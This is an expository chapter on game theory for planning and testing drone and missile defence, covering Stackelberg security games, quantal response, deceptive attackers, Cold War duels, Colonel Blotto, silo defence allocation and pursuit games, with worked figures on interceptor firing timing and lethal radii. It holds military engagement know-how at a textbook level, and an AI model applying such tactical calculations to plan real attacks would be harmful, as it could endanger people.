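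$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{\theta} m_\theta \sum_i x_i\,R^{\theta}_{i,\,j_\theta} \quad\text{subject to}\quad j_\theta \in \arg\max_{j \in J_\theta} \sum_i x_i\, C^{\theta}_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1,\quad x_i \ge 0 .$$

The expression to maximise is the garrison's average payoff over the possible types. The first constraint makes each type's tactic *j<sub>θ</sub>* its best response to the mixture. If a type has several equally good tactics, the usual convention is that it picks the one the garrison prefers.

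In the depot example, the enemy is one of two types. Type 1, the weak enemy, can send a single drone or a decoy raid. Type 2, the strong enemy, can also saturate the defence. The enemy is weak with probability *m*. Both types care only about getting through.

One way to solve the problem is to guess how each type will respond, find the best mixture consistent with the guess, and then compare the results. Suppose the weak enemy sends decoys and the strong one saturates. If the garrison fires early with probability *p*, decoys are the weak enemy's best choice when *p* is at least 0.2, and saturation is the strong enemy's best choice when *p* is at most 0.625. Within that range the garrison's average interception rate is

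$$m\,(0.9-0.4p) + (1-m)\,(0.4+0.4p).$$

This is a straight line in *p* with slope 0.4(1 − 2*m*), so its maximum is always at one end of the range. When *m* is below 0.5, the line rises and the garrison should fire early with probability 0.625. When *m* is above 0.5, the line falls and the best probability is 0.2. No other pair of responses gives a better result.

Guessing works here because there are only six pairs of responses. Ten types with ten tactics each would give ten billion combinations. DOBSS, an algorithm that Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues published in 2008, replaces the list of combinations with a yes-or-no variable for each tactic of each type, or a hundred variables in that case. According to An and Tambe, Los Angeles airport has used it to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols against several types of attacker.

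### The jump at one half

| Probability that the enemy is weak | Best probability of firing early | Average rate | Rate if the enemy is weak | Rate if the enemy is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.653 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.735 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.786 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

At *m* = 0.75, the garrison expects to stop 73.5 per cent of raids instead of 65. But a strong enemy will saturate, and the garrison will then stop 48 per cent. At *m* = 0.51, the garrison takes the same risk for an average gain of a third of a percentage point.

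This is hard to defend to a commander, because no intelligence analyst can tell 0.49 from 0.51. The number also changes over the weapon's life. Suppose the enemy is weak today with probability 0.75, and a weak enemy has an even chance of acquiring the drones for saturation within the ten years the threat description must cover. By then, *m* will be 0.375, and the doctrine should have gone back to 0.625.

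A simple remedy is to set a minimum acceptable result. If the garrison must stop at least 60 per cent of raids by the strong enemy, it has to fire early at least half the time. Firing early half the time gives an average of 0.675 at *m* = 0.75, and 0.70 against the weak enemy. The garrison gives up 6 points of its average to avoid losing 12 points if the intelligence is wrong. That seems a good trade for a weapon that will serve for years against an enemy that can buy more drones.

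### Doubt about what the enemy wants

Now suppose the enemy is strong, but the planner is unsure how much it minds losing drones. The planner's best estimate is still that the enemy weighs the losses from a saturation raid at a tenth of the value of a successful strike, but the true figure could be anything from zero to a fifth. The garrison commits to a mixture, which the enemy can observe.

If the garrison trusts the estimate, it should fire early very slightly more than half the time. A saturation raid then gets through with a probability of about 0.4, but is worth just under 0.3 to the enemy after subtracting the cost of the drones. A decoy raid is worth just over 0.3, so the enemy sends decoys. The garrison stops 70 per cent of raids, compared with 65 per cent when neither side sees the other's choice. But if the enemy minds losing drones even slightly less than the garrison thinks,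 it will saturate, and the rate drops to 60 per cent.

With payoff intervals, the planner doesn't have to rely on a single estimate. The planner gives a range for each uncertain payoff and picks the mixture with the best guaranteed result across it. The range here includes zero, so the answer is the ordinary minimax mixture, 0.625, with a rate of 0.65. A narrower range would improve the guarantee. If the planner could be sure that the cost was at least 0.05, the garrison could fire early just over 56 per cent of the time and stop at least 67 per cent.

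Quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, drops the assumption that the enemy always finds its best tactic. The enemy makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If tactic *j* is worth *U<sub>j</sub>* to the enemy, it chooses that tactic with probability

$$q_j = \frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}} .$$

λ measures the enemy's skill. At λ = 0 the enemy picks every tactic equally often, which brings back the unweighted average and the advice to always fire early. As λ grows, the enemy approaches a perfect best response. At λ = 10, the enemy chooses a tactic that is worse by a tenth of a strike about 37 per cent as often as the better one. The garrison's best probability of firing early is then about 0.55, if the estimated cost is right. The model is a useful check on the plan that trusted the estimate. That plan worked only because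 the enemy reliably chose the better of two almost equal tactics, whereas a real enemy would choose the worse one about half the time.

An and Tambe report that the US Coast Guard's patrol scheduler, PROTECT, models attackers with quantal response instead of assuming they are perfectly rational. Estimating the model's rationality parameter, λ, requires a record of many choices by similar opponents. A wildlife reserve with hundreds of poaching incidents may have such a record, but a garrison facing a new enemy will not.

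Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, is a method for advising only one side. The planner forecasts the enemy's behaviour by putting probabilities on its payoffs and working out what it would do in each case, then chooses the best response. If every cost from zero to a fifth is equally likely, the garrison should fire early 56 per cent of the time and expect the enemy to saturate with probability one quarter. The planner makes a new forecast for every doctrine under consideration, so the method allows for the enemy changing its tactics in response to the doctrine.

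Unlike Harsanyi's approach, the method does not require the enemy to share or even know the planner's beliefs, which its supporters see as an advantage. But the forecast is only as good as the probabilities in it. If the enemy cannot see the garrison's doctrine, the planner must also guess what the enemy expects the garrison to do, which brings back the endless chain of beliefs that Harsanyi cut short. In practice, analysts follow the chain for only a step or two.

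| Approach | What the planner supplies | Probability of firing early | Expected rate | Rate if the drones cost the enemy nothing and it plays perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | a cost of 0.1 | just over 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Payoff interval | a cost between 0 and 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Quantal response | a cost of 0.1, and λ = 10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial risk analysis | all costs from 0 to 0.2 equally likely | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

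Except for the single estimate, the approaches differ by at most two points in expected rate, far less than 40 flights could detect. Whether the enemy can saturate at all makes a 17-point difference. In this example, the planner should focus intelligence work on what the enemy can do and accept a rough range for its aims.

### Enemies that pretend

A garrison under repeated attack could try to learn the enemy's type from its raids. *Adversarial Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an undated project summary from the Radionavigation Lab at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a closely related problem in which an autonomous interceptor chases a drone whose target and cost function it does not know. The interceptor estimates both during the chase using machine learning and Kalman filtering, a standard way of tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The summary gives no results.

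An enemy can mislead a defender who learns from its behaviour. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2019) analyses an attacker who imitates a different type of attacker so that the defender misjudges which type it faces. In the paper's example, one guard protects two targets that are equally valuable to the defender. The attacker values the first at 3 and the second at 1. A defender who knows this guards the first target three-quarters of the time, and the attacker gets 0.75 on average. If the attacker acts as if the targets were equally valuable, the defender learns to split the guard's time evenly. The attacker then hits the first target, succeeds half the time and gets 1.5 on average.

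Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind it is always optimal for the attacker to mislead the defender into playing the maximin strategy, which has the best guaranteed result. The defender could have worked out that strategy without learning anything. The proof assumes that the attacker keeps up the deception for the whole game, and it leaves out what both sides lose while the defender is learning.

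At the depot, a weak enemy would gain by looking strong. If dummy launchers persuade the garrison that saturation is possible, the garrison will fire early with probability 0.625, and decoy raids will get through 35 per cent of the time instead of 18. The garrison would then lose the benefit of its intelligence but keep its guarantee.

A strong enemy that hides its strength is more dangerous. If it sends only decoys and single drones, and the garrison concludes that it is weak, 18 per cent of its raids get through, compared with 35 per cent if it had not hidden its strength. When it switches to saturation raids, 52 per cent get through until the garrison reacts. The enemy's success rate is therefore 17 percentage points lower while it pretends and 17 points higher during the surprise, so pretending helps it only if the surprise lasts longer than the pretence or comes on a night that matters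 more. The enemy gives up much less by hiding its drones during peacetime exercises, and a threat description that relies on watching exercises is vulnerable to this. Gan and colleagues leave out sudden switches from pretence to full strength because they would reveal the deception and complicate the analysis.

They propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule that fixes how it will act on whatever it learns. In the two-target example, a defender who learns that the targets are equally valuable guards the second one 49 per cent of the time instead of 50. An attacker who really valued them equally would then attack the second target. The pretender has to do the same to keep up the pretence, and gets about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

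A policy's score is the lowest ratio, over all attacker types, of what the defender gets to what it would have got if the attacker had been honest about its type. For a finite list of types, an algorithm finds the best policy efficiently, and under that policy no type gains by pretending to be another. In simulations with randomly generated attackers, the best policy barely improved on ignoring the deception. When the simulations also included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, the others had someone useful to imitate. Ignoring the deception then became much worse, and the best policy recovered most of the loss. The evidence comes entirely from simulated games.

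The same trick can expose a bluff at the depot. If the garrison fires early 60 per cent of the time instead of 62.5, it gives up only one point, and a strong enemy will prefer saturation. A weak enemy cannot saturate, so it keeps sending decoys and reveals its weakness. But a strong enemy could pass for a weak one by also sending decoys, losing only two points per raid. The garrison can therefore expose a bluff with little loss but not a hidden capability, and the floor of 60 per cent is better protection against hidden capability.

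## Duels, timing games and weapon allocation solved in the Cold War

The interception rates in the depot's table would have to come from flights, and there will be no flights for a tactic the enemy has not used yet. Between the late 1940s and the 1960s, mathematicians working for the US military solved a number of small combat games exactly. A planner can use their solutions to estimate a missing payoff or to check a simulation against a known answer.

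Most of the work came from RAND, a California research organisation funded by the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted to know when a bomber's gunner should open fire and how to split aircraft between missions, and in both cases the best answer depends on what the enemy does. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, recalls that game theory looked promising at RAND because it was the first model that seemed to suit situations partly under an opponent's control, and because its minimax solution was safe, since an enemy who played badly could only help you.

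O. G. Haywood, an Air Force officer, argued in "Military Decision and Game Theory" (1954) that American doctrine followed minimax reasoning, because it told commanders to plan against what an enemy could do without guessing what it meant to do. One of his examples is General George Kenney's search for a Japanese convoy in 1943. If Kenney searched the northern route first, he could expect two days of bombing whichever way the convoy sailed. If he searched the southern route first, he could expect one day if the convoy went north and three if it went south. Searching north therefore guaranteed him an expected two days, and the convoy could hold him to two by sailing north, so neither side needed to randomise. Both sides chose the northern route. Haywood did this analysis a decade later, so the example is not evidence that anyone used game theory at the time.

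### Noisy duels

*David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, a teaching sheet, quotes the mathematician on how the subject began. Some colleagues at RAND asked when two people advancing on each other, with one bullet each, should shoot. They worked out the answer in about a day.

Suppose two duellists, each with one bullet, walk toward each other from time 0 to time 1, and a shot at time *t* hits with probability *t*. In a noisy duel, each knows when the other has fired. If one fires and misses, the other can wait until time 1 and hit with certainty. So a duellist who fires first at time *t* survives with probability *t*, and one whose opponent fires first at time *t* survives with probability 1 − *t*. Both should fire at *t* = ½, where these probabilities are equal. Firing earlier gives less than an even chance of survival, and planning to fire later gives an opponent who fires just before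 better than an even chance.

If the two sides have different accuracies, *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*), they should both fire when *p*(*t*) + *q*(*t*) = 1. *Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019) works through a case in which one side's accuracy is *t* and the other's is *t*². Both fire at about *t* = 0.62, and the better shot wins 62 per cent of the time.

Suppose the enemy arms some drones with one rocket each to fire at the interceptor's launcher. The launcher and an armed drone are then in a duel. If the launcher also has only one shot, and intelligence suggests accuracies like Ha's, the planner can add a column for armed drones to the depot's table and enter a provisional 0.62 for a weapon that times its shot well.

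The duel also shows why ordinary range trials can mislead: target drones don't shoot back. Against a harmless target the best policy is to wait until a miss is impossible, so engineers who tune the software on such trials will tend to make it fire late. Suppose both sides are equally accurate. A weapon that waits until its hit probability reaches 0.8 will hit 80 per cent of unarmed targets, but if an armed drone fires just before that point, the launcher will survive only about 20 per cent of the time. A weapon that fires at 0.5 hits only half its targets on the range, but no opponent can reduce its chance of winning below 50 per cent. Range trials would therefore favour the weapon that fires at 0.8, although it does worse against an armed drone that times its shot well.

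To judge whether a weapon fires at the right time, testers need the enemy's accuracy curve as well as the weapon's, and trials of the weapon won't reveal the enemy's. If they believe that the enemy's accuracy is *t*² when it is really *t*, they will approve a weapon that fires at *t* = 0.62, and an enemy who fires just before that will destroy the launcher 62 per cent of the time. Errors in the weapon's own curve matter less. Forty flights at one range can easily give an estimated hit rate of 65 per cent when the true rate is 50. If the whole estimated curve is 15 points too high, the weapon fires at 0.425 instead of 0.5, and the launcher's chance of surviving falls by 7.5 points.

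A noisy duel assumes that each side detects the other's shot. A launcher that sees a rocket fly past should hold its fire until it cannot miss. An enemy could exploit this by faking a launch, so that the launcher holds its fire while the real rocket is still on the rail, and this scenario is worth testing. *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* models a duel in which one side always sees the other but is itself detected only at a random distance, and doesn't know when this has happened. At RAND, Quade (1949), in *The Duel with Time of Flight Not Zero*, analysed shots that take time to arrive, as an interceptor drone does.

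### Silent duels

Blackwell then proposed making the guns silent, so neither side knows whether the other has fired unless the shot hits. Always firing at ½ now fails, because an opponent who fires just before ½ wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, and both miss in the remaining quarter.

The solution is to fire at a random time, and it takes only a few lines to find the right distribution. Let one duellist fire with probability density *f*(*t*), starting no earlier than some time *a*. Write

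$$H(s) = \int_a^s t\,f(t)\,dt$$

for the chance that this duellist fires before *s* with a shot that would hit, and *M* = *H*(1) for the overall chance of a hit. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. If the opponent fires at *s*, the first duellist wins with probability *H*(*s*) + (1 − *s*)(*M* − *H*(*s*)) and loses with probability *s*(1 − *H*(*s*)). The difference is

$$M - s + s\,\bigl(2H(s) - M\bigr).$$

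The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and this expression must equal zero at every time when the opponent might fire. Hence

$$2H(s) = 1 + M - \frac{M}{s}.$$

At *s* = 1 the left side is 2*M* and the right side is 1, so *M* = ½. At *s* = *a* the left side is 0, so *a* = *M*/(1 + *M*) = ⅓. Differentiating both sides gives 2*s f*(*s*) = *M*/*s*², and so

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{4t^3} \quad \text{for } \tfrac13 \le t \le 1 .$$

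The density integrates to 1 over that interval. An opponent who fires at a time *s* < ⅓ gives the first duellist an average payoff of ½ − 3*s*/2, which is positive, so firing that early doesn't help the opponent. Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, derive the same density another way and credit its publication to Samuel Karlin's 1959 book on infinite games.

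A weapon following this rule would fire before its accuracy reached ½ on about 25 of 40 flights, between ½ and 0.8 on about 12, and above 0.8 on about 3. This spread is correct in a silent duel, where firing at the same range every time would be a fault, but a tester who sent 40 identical targets down the same path would probably report the weapon as unreliable. The tester should also check that the enemy can't predict the firing range from anything it can observe. Software that starts from the same random seed each time it is switched on would pass a check of the distribution of ranges and still be predictable.

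The best rule changes if the duel starts late, as it would if the radar picked up a low-flying drone only when it was already close. Ha solves this case too, with equal accuracies:

| Accuracy when the duel starts | Best rule |
|---|---|
| up to ⅓ | wait, then fire at random with the density above |
| 0.4 | fire at once with probability 5/8; otherwise wait until at least 0.5 |
| 0.5 or more | fire at once |

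RAND's *On Games of Timing* describes the same pattern for a class of symmetric games, in which the best strategy is either a density that begins at some point or a density with an extra chance of firing at the very start. For the depot, this means testers should deliberately vary the detection range, because a weapon that always waits until 0.5 looks the same as a good one in some trials, and the difference shows only when detection is late.

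In *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, Shapley (1949) proved that players in some duels do not need mixed strategies if they can vary their rate of fire continuously. The result might apply to a gun but hardly to a launcher with a few interceptors.

### Colonel Blotto

In a Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields at the same time, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, traces the game to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1921 solved it for equal forces and three equally valuable battlefields. Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner solved it for unequal forces on two battlefields in a 1950 memorandum for the Air Force that also gave the colonel his name. Their solution remained the state of the art until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson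 solved the game for unequal forces on three or more equally valuable battlefields.

Suppose the depot has two equally valuable bunkers. Every evening the garrison places its interceptors beside them and can't move them until morning. The enemy has two drones. Each interceptor stops one drone for certain, and a bunker is lost if more drones attack it than there are interceptors beside it.

| Interceptors | Best placement | Average bunkers lost | Lost if the enemy knows the placement |
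|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | either bunker | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | both at one bunker, both at the other, or one at each, with equal probability | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | two at one bunker and one at the other, chosen by coin toss | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | two at each | 0 | 0 |

To check the row for two interceptors, suppose the enemy sends both drones to the first bunker. The bunker falls if the garrison has split its interceptors or put both at the second bunker, which happens two times in three. If the enemy sends one drone to each bunker, one gets through whenever the garrison has put both interceptors at the same bunker, which also happens two times in three. If the enemy uses the same mixture, the garrison cannot do better than this.

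The last column matters for trials because the second and third interceptors appear to achieve nothing if the garrison uses the same placement every night and the red team has been watching. A buyer who relied on such a trial might cancel them, although randomised placement would reduce the losses by a third and then by half.

Roberson's result applies to forces that can be divided as finely as the commander likes. If the weaker side is not too badly outnumbered, its share of the battlefields is half the ratio of its forces to the other side's. With 40 units against 50 and ten battlefields, it wins four on average. It abandons a fifth of the battlefields, chosen at random, and concentrates its forces on the rest. If 40 units win almost nothing against 50 in a simulation, the weaker side is probably spreading its forces too evenly.

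Much of the recent work uses a variant called General Lotto, in which a commander only has to stay within budget on average. Paarporn and Marden explain that this makes the game solvable for any combination of forces, while the original is solvable only in special cases. The variant is less realistic, though, because a battery with 20 interceptors can't fire 25 one night and make up for it later.

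### Air campaigns

In an air campaign, commanders reallocate their surviving forces before every strike. Berkovitz and Dresher (1959), in *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War*, gave each side three tasks for its aircraft: attacking enemy air forces, defending against such attacks and supporting troops on the ground. Only ground support counts directly towards the payoff. *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* repeats the analysis with separate bombers and fighters, and finds that both sides should put everything into ground support in the last strikes of a campaign.

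Suppose an aircraft sent against enemy airfields destroys 0.3 enemy aircraft on average, and each surviving enemy aircraft flies one support mission per strike. With three strikes left after this one, the attack prevents 0.9 enemy missions, less than the one support mission the aircraft could have flown itself. With four left, it prevents 1.2. Ignoring air defence, the aircraft should switch from attacking airfields to ground support when four strikes remain, counting the current one. The best time to switch depends on the loss rates, and Dresher (1954), in *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign*, had already derived the best tactics as a function of those rates.

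A fixed end date can spoil a trial in the same way. Interceptors left over after the last night of a week-long exercise are worth nothing unless the scoring counts them, so a sensible garrison will fire at anything that night, and software trained in simulations of fixed length will learn to do the same. Results from that night are therefore a poor guide to how the weapon would behave in a war of unknown length. Testers can prevent this by concealing the end date or by giving the remaining interceptors a value in the scoring.

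### Preferential missile defence

When a defender has too few interceptors to protect every target, defending some targets well can save more than defending all of them equally. Suppose 40 warheads are heading for 20 missile silos, two for each. The defender has 20 perfect interceptors that can each protect any silo, and can see where the warheads are going before launching any interceptors. Sending one interceptor to each silo stops half of the warheads but loses all 20 silos. Sending two to each of ten silos stops the same number of warheads and saves those ten silos.

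Here the attacker can do no better than sending two warheads at each silo. If it sent four at each of ten silos, the ten it ignored would survive, along with the five that the defender could still protect. The attacker does better if the defender has to assign interceptors to silos in advance and the attacker expects two at each defended silo. It can then send three warheads at each of 13 silos and destroy all 13, whichever ones the defender protects. The defender therefore has to vary both which silos it protects and how many interceptors it assigns to each.

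Counting interceptions would give both plans the same score, 20 out of 40. At the depot, a weapon that saved its last interceptor for a drone threatening the ammunition, and so let another hit an empty shed, would score worse than one that fired at everything. The payoff should be what survives, and the trial should record which drones the weapon held fire on.

### Pursuit games

Once the interceptor is in the air, it has to catch a target that may be dodging. Rufus Isaacs studied this problem at RAND in the 1950s and published his theory in *Differential Games* (1965). In a differential game, both players steer continuously and their positions change according to differential equations.

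In his best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in an open car park. The car is faster, but can't turn tightly. The pedestrian is slower and can change direction instantly. Isaacs found when the driver can catch the pedestrian from any starting position. Let γ be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, and β the distance at which the car catches the pedestrian, divided by the car's minimum turning radius. Capture is always possible if

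$$\beta > \sqrt{1-\gamma^2} + \gamma \arcsin\gamma - 1 .$$

If β is smaller, the pedestrian can sidestep at the last moment from some starting positions, and the driver never catches up.

For an interceptor with a turning radius of 40 metres chasing a drone at half its speed, the right side is about 0.13, so the warhead has to be lethal at a little over 5 metres. If the drone flies at 80 per cent of the interceptor's speed, the warhead has to be lethal at nearly 14 metres. The model is two-dimensional, with constant speeds and perfect sight on both sides, so real figures will differ. But if a simulated interceptor with a lethal radius of 3 metres always catches the slower drone under these conditions, either the simulation has an error or the simulated drone is not dodging well. Tests against targets that fly straight will not reveal the problem.

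### What the critics said

By 1964, according to Dalkey, work at RAND on military applications of game theory had slowed to a trickle. One reason he gives is that games with interesting military content had proved extremely hard to solve, and a game in which each side had both attack and defence looked hopeless even with the best computers. Fulkerson and Johnson (1957), in *A Tactical Air Game*, for example, solved their model for the symmetric case, in which both sides lose aircraft at the same rate. Dalkey's other reason is that most wars, especially nuclear ones, are not zero-sum, and theories of how to play non-zero-sum games usually assumed some cooperation between the players.

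Dalkey used a simple model of nuclear war to show how much the outcome depends on the payoffs. Each side can attack the other's weapons or its cities. If the payoffs are just win, lose or draw, both sides attack cities and both are destroyed. When Dalkey instead assumed that each side becomes increasingly reluctant to accept damage as it approaches a disastrous level, the game had a stable solution in which neither side suffers critical damage. He admitted that his payoffs were probably a vast oversimplification, and nobody had evidence for them.

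Most of the solved games also have only two players. Alpern and Howard solve a silent duel for any number of marksmen, but each fires at a separate target, and the prize goes to whoever hits from the greatest distance. If they share the prize when everyone misses, nobody fires until the chance of a hit is at least 1/(*n* + 1), so firing starts at 1/5 with four marksmen and at 1/3 with two. The model fits competing firms better than a swarm of drones attacking one launcher.

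It is hard to show that any of this work changed a war plan. Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir of Pentagon analysis in the 1960s, describes a high-level study of every kind of programme for limiting the damage from a nuclear attack. Allocation problems therefore certainly reached senior officials, but that does not mean any official followed the solution to a game. Berkovitz and Dresher discussed what their results might mean for war gaming, which is a more modest use than war planning and probably the right one.

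Dalkey thought game theory was worth reconsidering as one part of a family of models. A simple game searches thousands of strategies quickly, and a detailed simulation then tests the few that look good. RAND's version compared 160 strategies for each side, about 25,000 pairs, in two minutes. After it discarded strategies that were never better than some alternative, at most six ever remained on either side. Dalkey called the results hypotheses that needed further testing. He relied mainly on simulation to check them because he considered field tests poor imitations of war with ambiguous results. Weapons testers have reason to be less pessimistic about field tests, because one interceptor against one drone is far easier to stage than a nuclear exchange.

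Researchers have continued to extend the old games. Mesic and Hamilton's RAND brief, *A Simple Game-Theoretic Approach to Suppression of Enemy Defenses* (2004), models attacks on air defences as a two-player game because their success often depends on what the defender does. *Noisy fighter-bomber duel* (2009) gives a numerical procedure for a problem close to the one in Bellman and Blackwell's *A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (1949), in which a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacks a bomber that fires intermittently. Paarporn and Marden list uses of Blotto games in cybersecurity, elections and infrastructure protection. They also say that control engineers have neglected the game because it is complex to analyse, so a test team that wants to use it will probably have to train its own people first.

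## Grouping battlefield tactics into a game small enough to solve

The Cold War analysts could solve their games because they gave each side very few choices. The depot's game is just as small, with two firing doctrines and three enemy tactics, but only because it sorts every possible raid into one of three kinds. A real enemy has far more options, so the planner has to decide which differences between raids to ignore. Game theorists call the resulting smaller game an abstraction of the larger one.

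### Counting the plans

Suppose ten drones attack the depot, and at each of twenty steps each drone can fly straight on, turn left, turn right, climb or dive. One drone has 5<sup>20</sup> possible paths, or about 95 trillion, and ten drones have 5<sup>200</sup> combinations of paths, or about 6 × 10<sup>139</sup>. Mutzari, Deb and colleagues count an attacker's plans in a similar way in *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025), but also let each drone choose when to strike. A drone with two bombs can strike at up to two of its twenty steps, which gives it 211 choices of timing and raises the total for ten drones to about 10<sup>163</sup>.

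The drones follow these fixed plans whatever the garrison does, but an enemy that reacts has many more plans to choose from. If a single drone learns after each step whether the garrison has launched an interceptor, a complete strategy needs an instruction for every possible history of launches, 1,048,575 in all. The number of such strategies has more than 700,000 digits, so the depot's testers can try almost none of them in their 40 flights.

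Published problems are no smaller. Li and colleagues mention a road-security problem in which the attacker has about 10<sup>18</sup> strategies, and *SAGA* (2026) cites 10<sup>650</sup> possible states for the late stages of the computer strategy game FreeCiv. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) concludes that testers cannot try even a representative sample of the situations an autonomous system might face. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because even without an enemy, nobody knows how often each situation will occur.

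Some plans can be merged without any loss of accuracy. If the ten drones are identical, plans that differ only in which drone takes which role are equivalent, and merging them divides the number of fixed plans by about 3.6 million. That still leaves about 10<sup>133</sup>, so the planner also has to merge plans that are not equivalent.

### Merging tactics

Decoy raids and saturation raids both send many objects at once, so a planner might merge them into a single "mass attack" and average their interception rates.

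| Doctrine | Direct attack | Mass attack (average) | Worst case, small game | Worst case, full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fire early | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Always fire late | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Fire early with probability 0.625 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the small game, all three doctrines have the same guarantee, and a planner would naturally choose early firing because it also does best against a single drone. But the real enemy can then send only decoys, and half of them will succeed. The small game has the correct value, 0.65, but doesn't show how to achieve it.

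Averaging assumes that an enemy who has decided on a mass attack is equally likely to use decoys or saturation. It gives the correct game value only because the enemy's best mixture happens to be half and half. If the planner had instead weighted the average by last year's raids, and 80 per cent of those had used decoys, the best doctrine in the small game would be to fire late every time, with a predicted rate of 0.80, but the rate against saturation would be only 0.40.

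Alternatively, the planner can give the merged tactic the lower of the two rates for each doctrine, 0.50 for early firing and 0.40 for late. The best choice is then always to fire early, which guarantees the garrison a rate of 0.50. This rule never overstates a guarantee, but here the garrison misses the extra 0.15 it could have gained by mixing the two doctrines.

Planners can safely merge tactics that have similar consequences. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) describes abstraction as clustering actions, ideally so that all the actions in a cluster lead to identical continuations of the game. Two makes of decoy with the same radar echo might belong in the same cluster. Decoys and saturation don't, because early firing does 0.30 worse against decoys than against saturation, and late firing does 0.50 better.

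### Merging what a player can see

An information abstraction groups situations instead of tactics, so a player has to act the same way, or with the same probabilities, in every situation in a group. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) measures how much this weakens the player's strategy by letting an opponent who plays the full, unmerged game respond as well as possible.

Suppose a better radar could tell decoys from saturation before the first launch. The garrison could then fire late against decoys and early against everything else, which would guarantee 0.80. If the planner's model merged the two radar pictures, the calculated guarantee would stay at 0.65 and the model would show no benefit from the new radar. By contrast, merging what the enemy can see makes the weapon look better than it is.

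Black and Darken, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, tried this kind of merging in a simple wargame played on hexagons. In *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay* (2024), they describe training software on a view that showed the two rings of hexagons around the moving unit in full and compressed the rest of the board into a weighted summary. With this weighting, a half-strength unit four hexagons away produces the same number as a full-strength unit nearly six hexagons away.

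With training limited to 10 million steps, the software with the compressed view still outscored software that received the whole board, by 181 to 32 on the smallest board and by −909 to −1,307 on the largest. But a simple scripted player scored 129 on the largest board. Black and Darken measured every score against that scripted player, so their results don't show how the software would do against an opponent that looks for its blind spots. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024) proposes several levels of detail, with a compressed view of the whole board for a "manager" program and a close-up view for an "operator" program that moves a unit.

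### Keeping to named tactics

A planner can also list only the tactics that appear in military doctrine. *Pattern-Derived Visual Swarm Games* (2026) reduces swarm defence to four formations for the defender (ring, screen, wedge and dispersed) and four for the attacker (line, column, pincer and cloud). This gives a table of 16 payoffs, which is quick to solve. Officers can recognise the names, and intelligence staff can say which formations the enemy practises. But the game leaves out anything the enemy hasn't practised yet, and any blend of two formations. The model also doesn't describe the formations in physical units, so testers can't check its scores directly against flights.

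The number of plans on the list affects the result. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) generated 50 artificial scenarios, fixed one Blue plan in each, and drew Red's plans at random from a generator. They scored Blue's advantage on a scale where 0.5 means an even match. Blue scored 0.516 against a single Red plan, 0.485 against the best of eight and 0.479 against the best of sixteen.

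Their scoring has a weakness that other planners could easily copy. It subtracts the quality of Red's plan from the quality of Blue's, so Red's best choice is its highest-quality plan, whatever Blue does. No tactic can be better than another against early firing but worse against late firing, so neither side ever needs to mix tactics and there is no reason to use game theory.

### Tactics with adjustable settings

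A planner can describe a family of tactics with a few numbers instead of listing each tactic separately. A decoy raid, for example, might be described by one number, the time between the decoys and the real drone, which could be anywhere from 0 to 60 seconds. The planner then picks a few values from that range to solve the game or fly the trials. Kroer and Sandholm write in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* that modellers usually pick these values by rule of thumb, with no bound on the error.

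Suppose the testers fly gaps of 0, 20, 40 and 60 seconds. No untested gap is more than 10 seconds from a tested one, so if the interception rate changes by at most 0.01 per second, the rate at the worst gap is at most 0.10 lower than at the worst tested gap. But if the launcher takes 12 seconds to reload, the rate may drop suddenly at gaps just under 12 seconds, and the trials could miss it. Like a designed experiment, the bound depends on smooth behaviour, so testers should ask the engineers about reload times and software thresholds before choosing the gaps.

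### Splitting the engagement

Another way to shrink the game is to cut a raid into stages and solve each separately. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, divides the defence into assigning targets, flying towards them and the final chase. It uses a standard steering rule for the chase and solves an approximate game for the flight towards the targets. The game's solution can change the target first assigned to each guard drone, which partly makes up for what is lost by separating the stages.

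In simulations with evasive intruders, Allen's tactics had a 96.8 per cent chance of a successful defence, compared with 94.6 per cent for tactics that optimise the defenders' moves against a fixed model of the intruders. However, the simulated drones fly in two dimensions at constant speed, the defenders are always faster than the intruders, and the intruders' movements don't depend on where the defenders are. The gain may therefore not carry over to intruders that react to the defenders.

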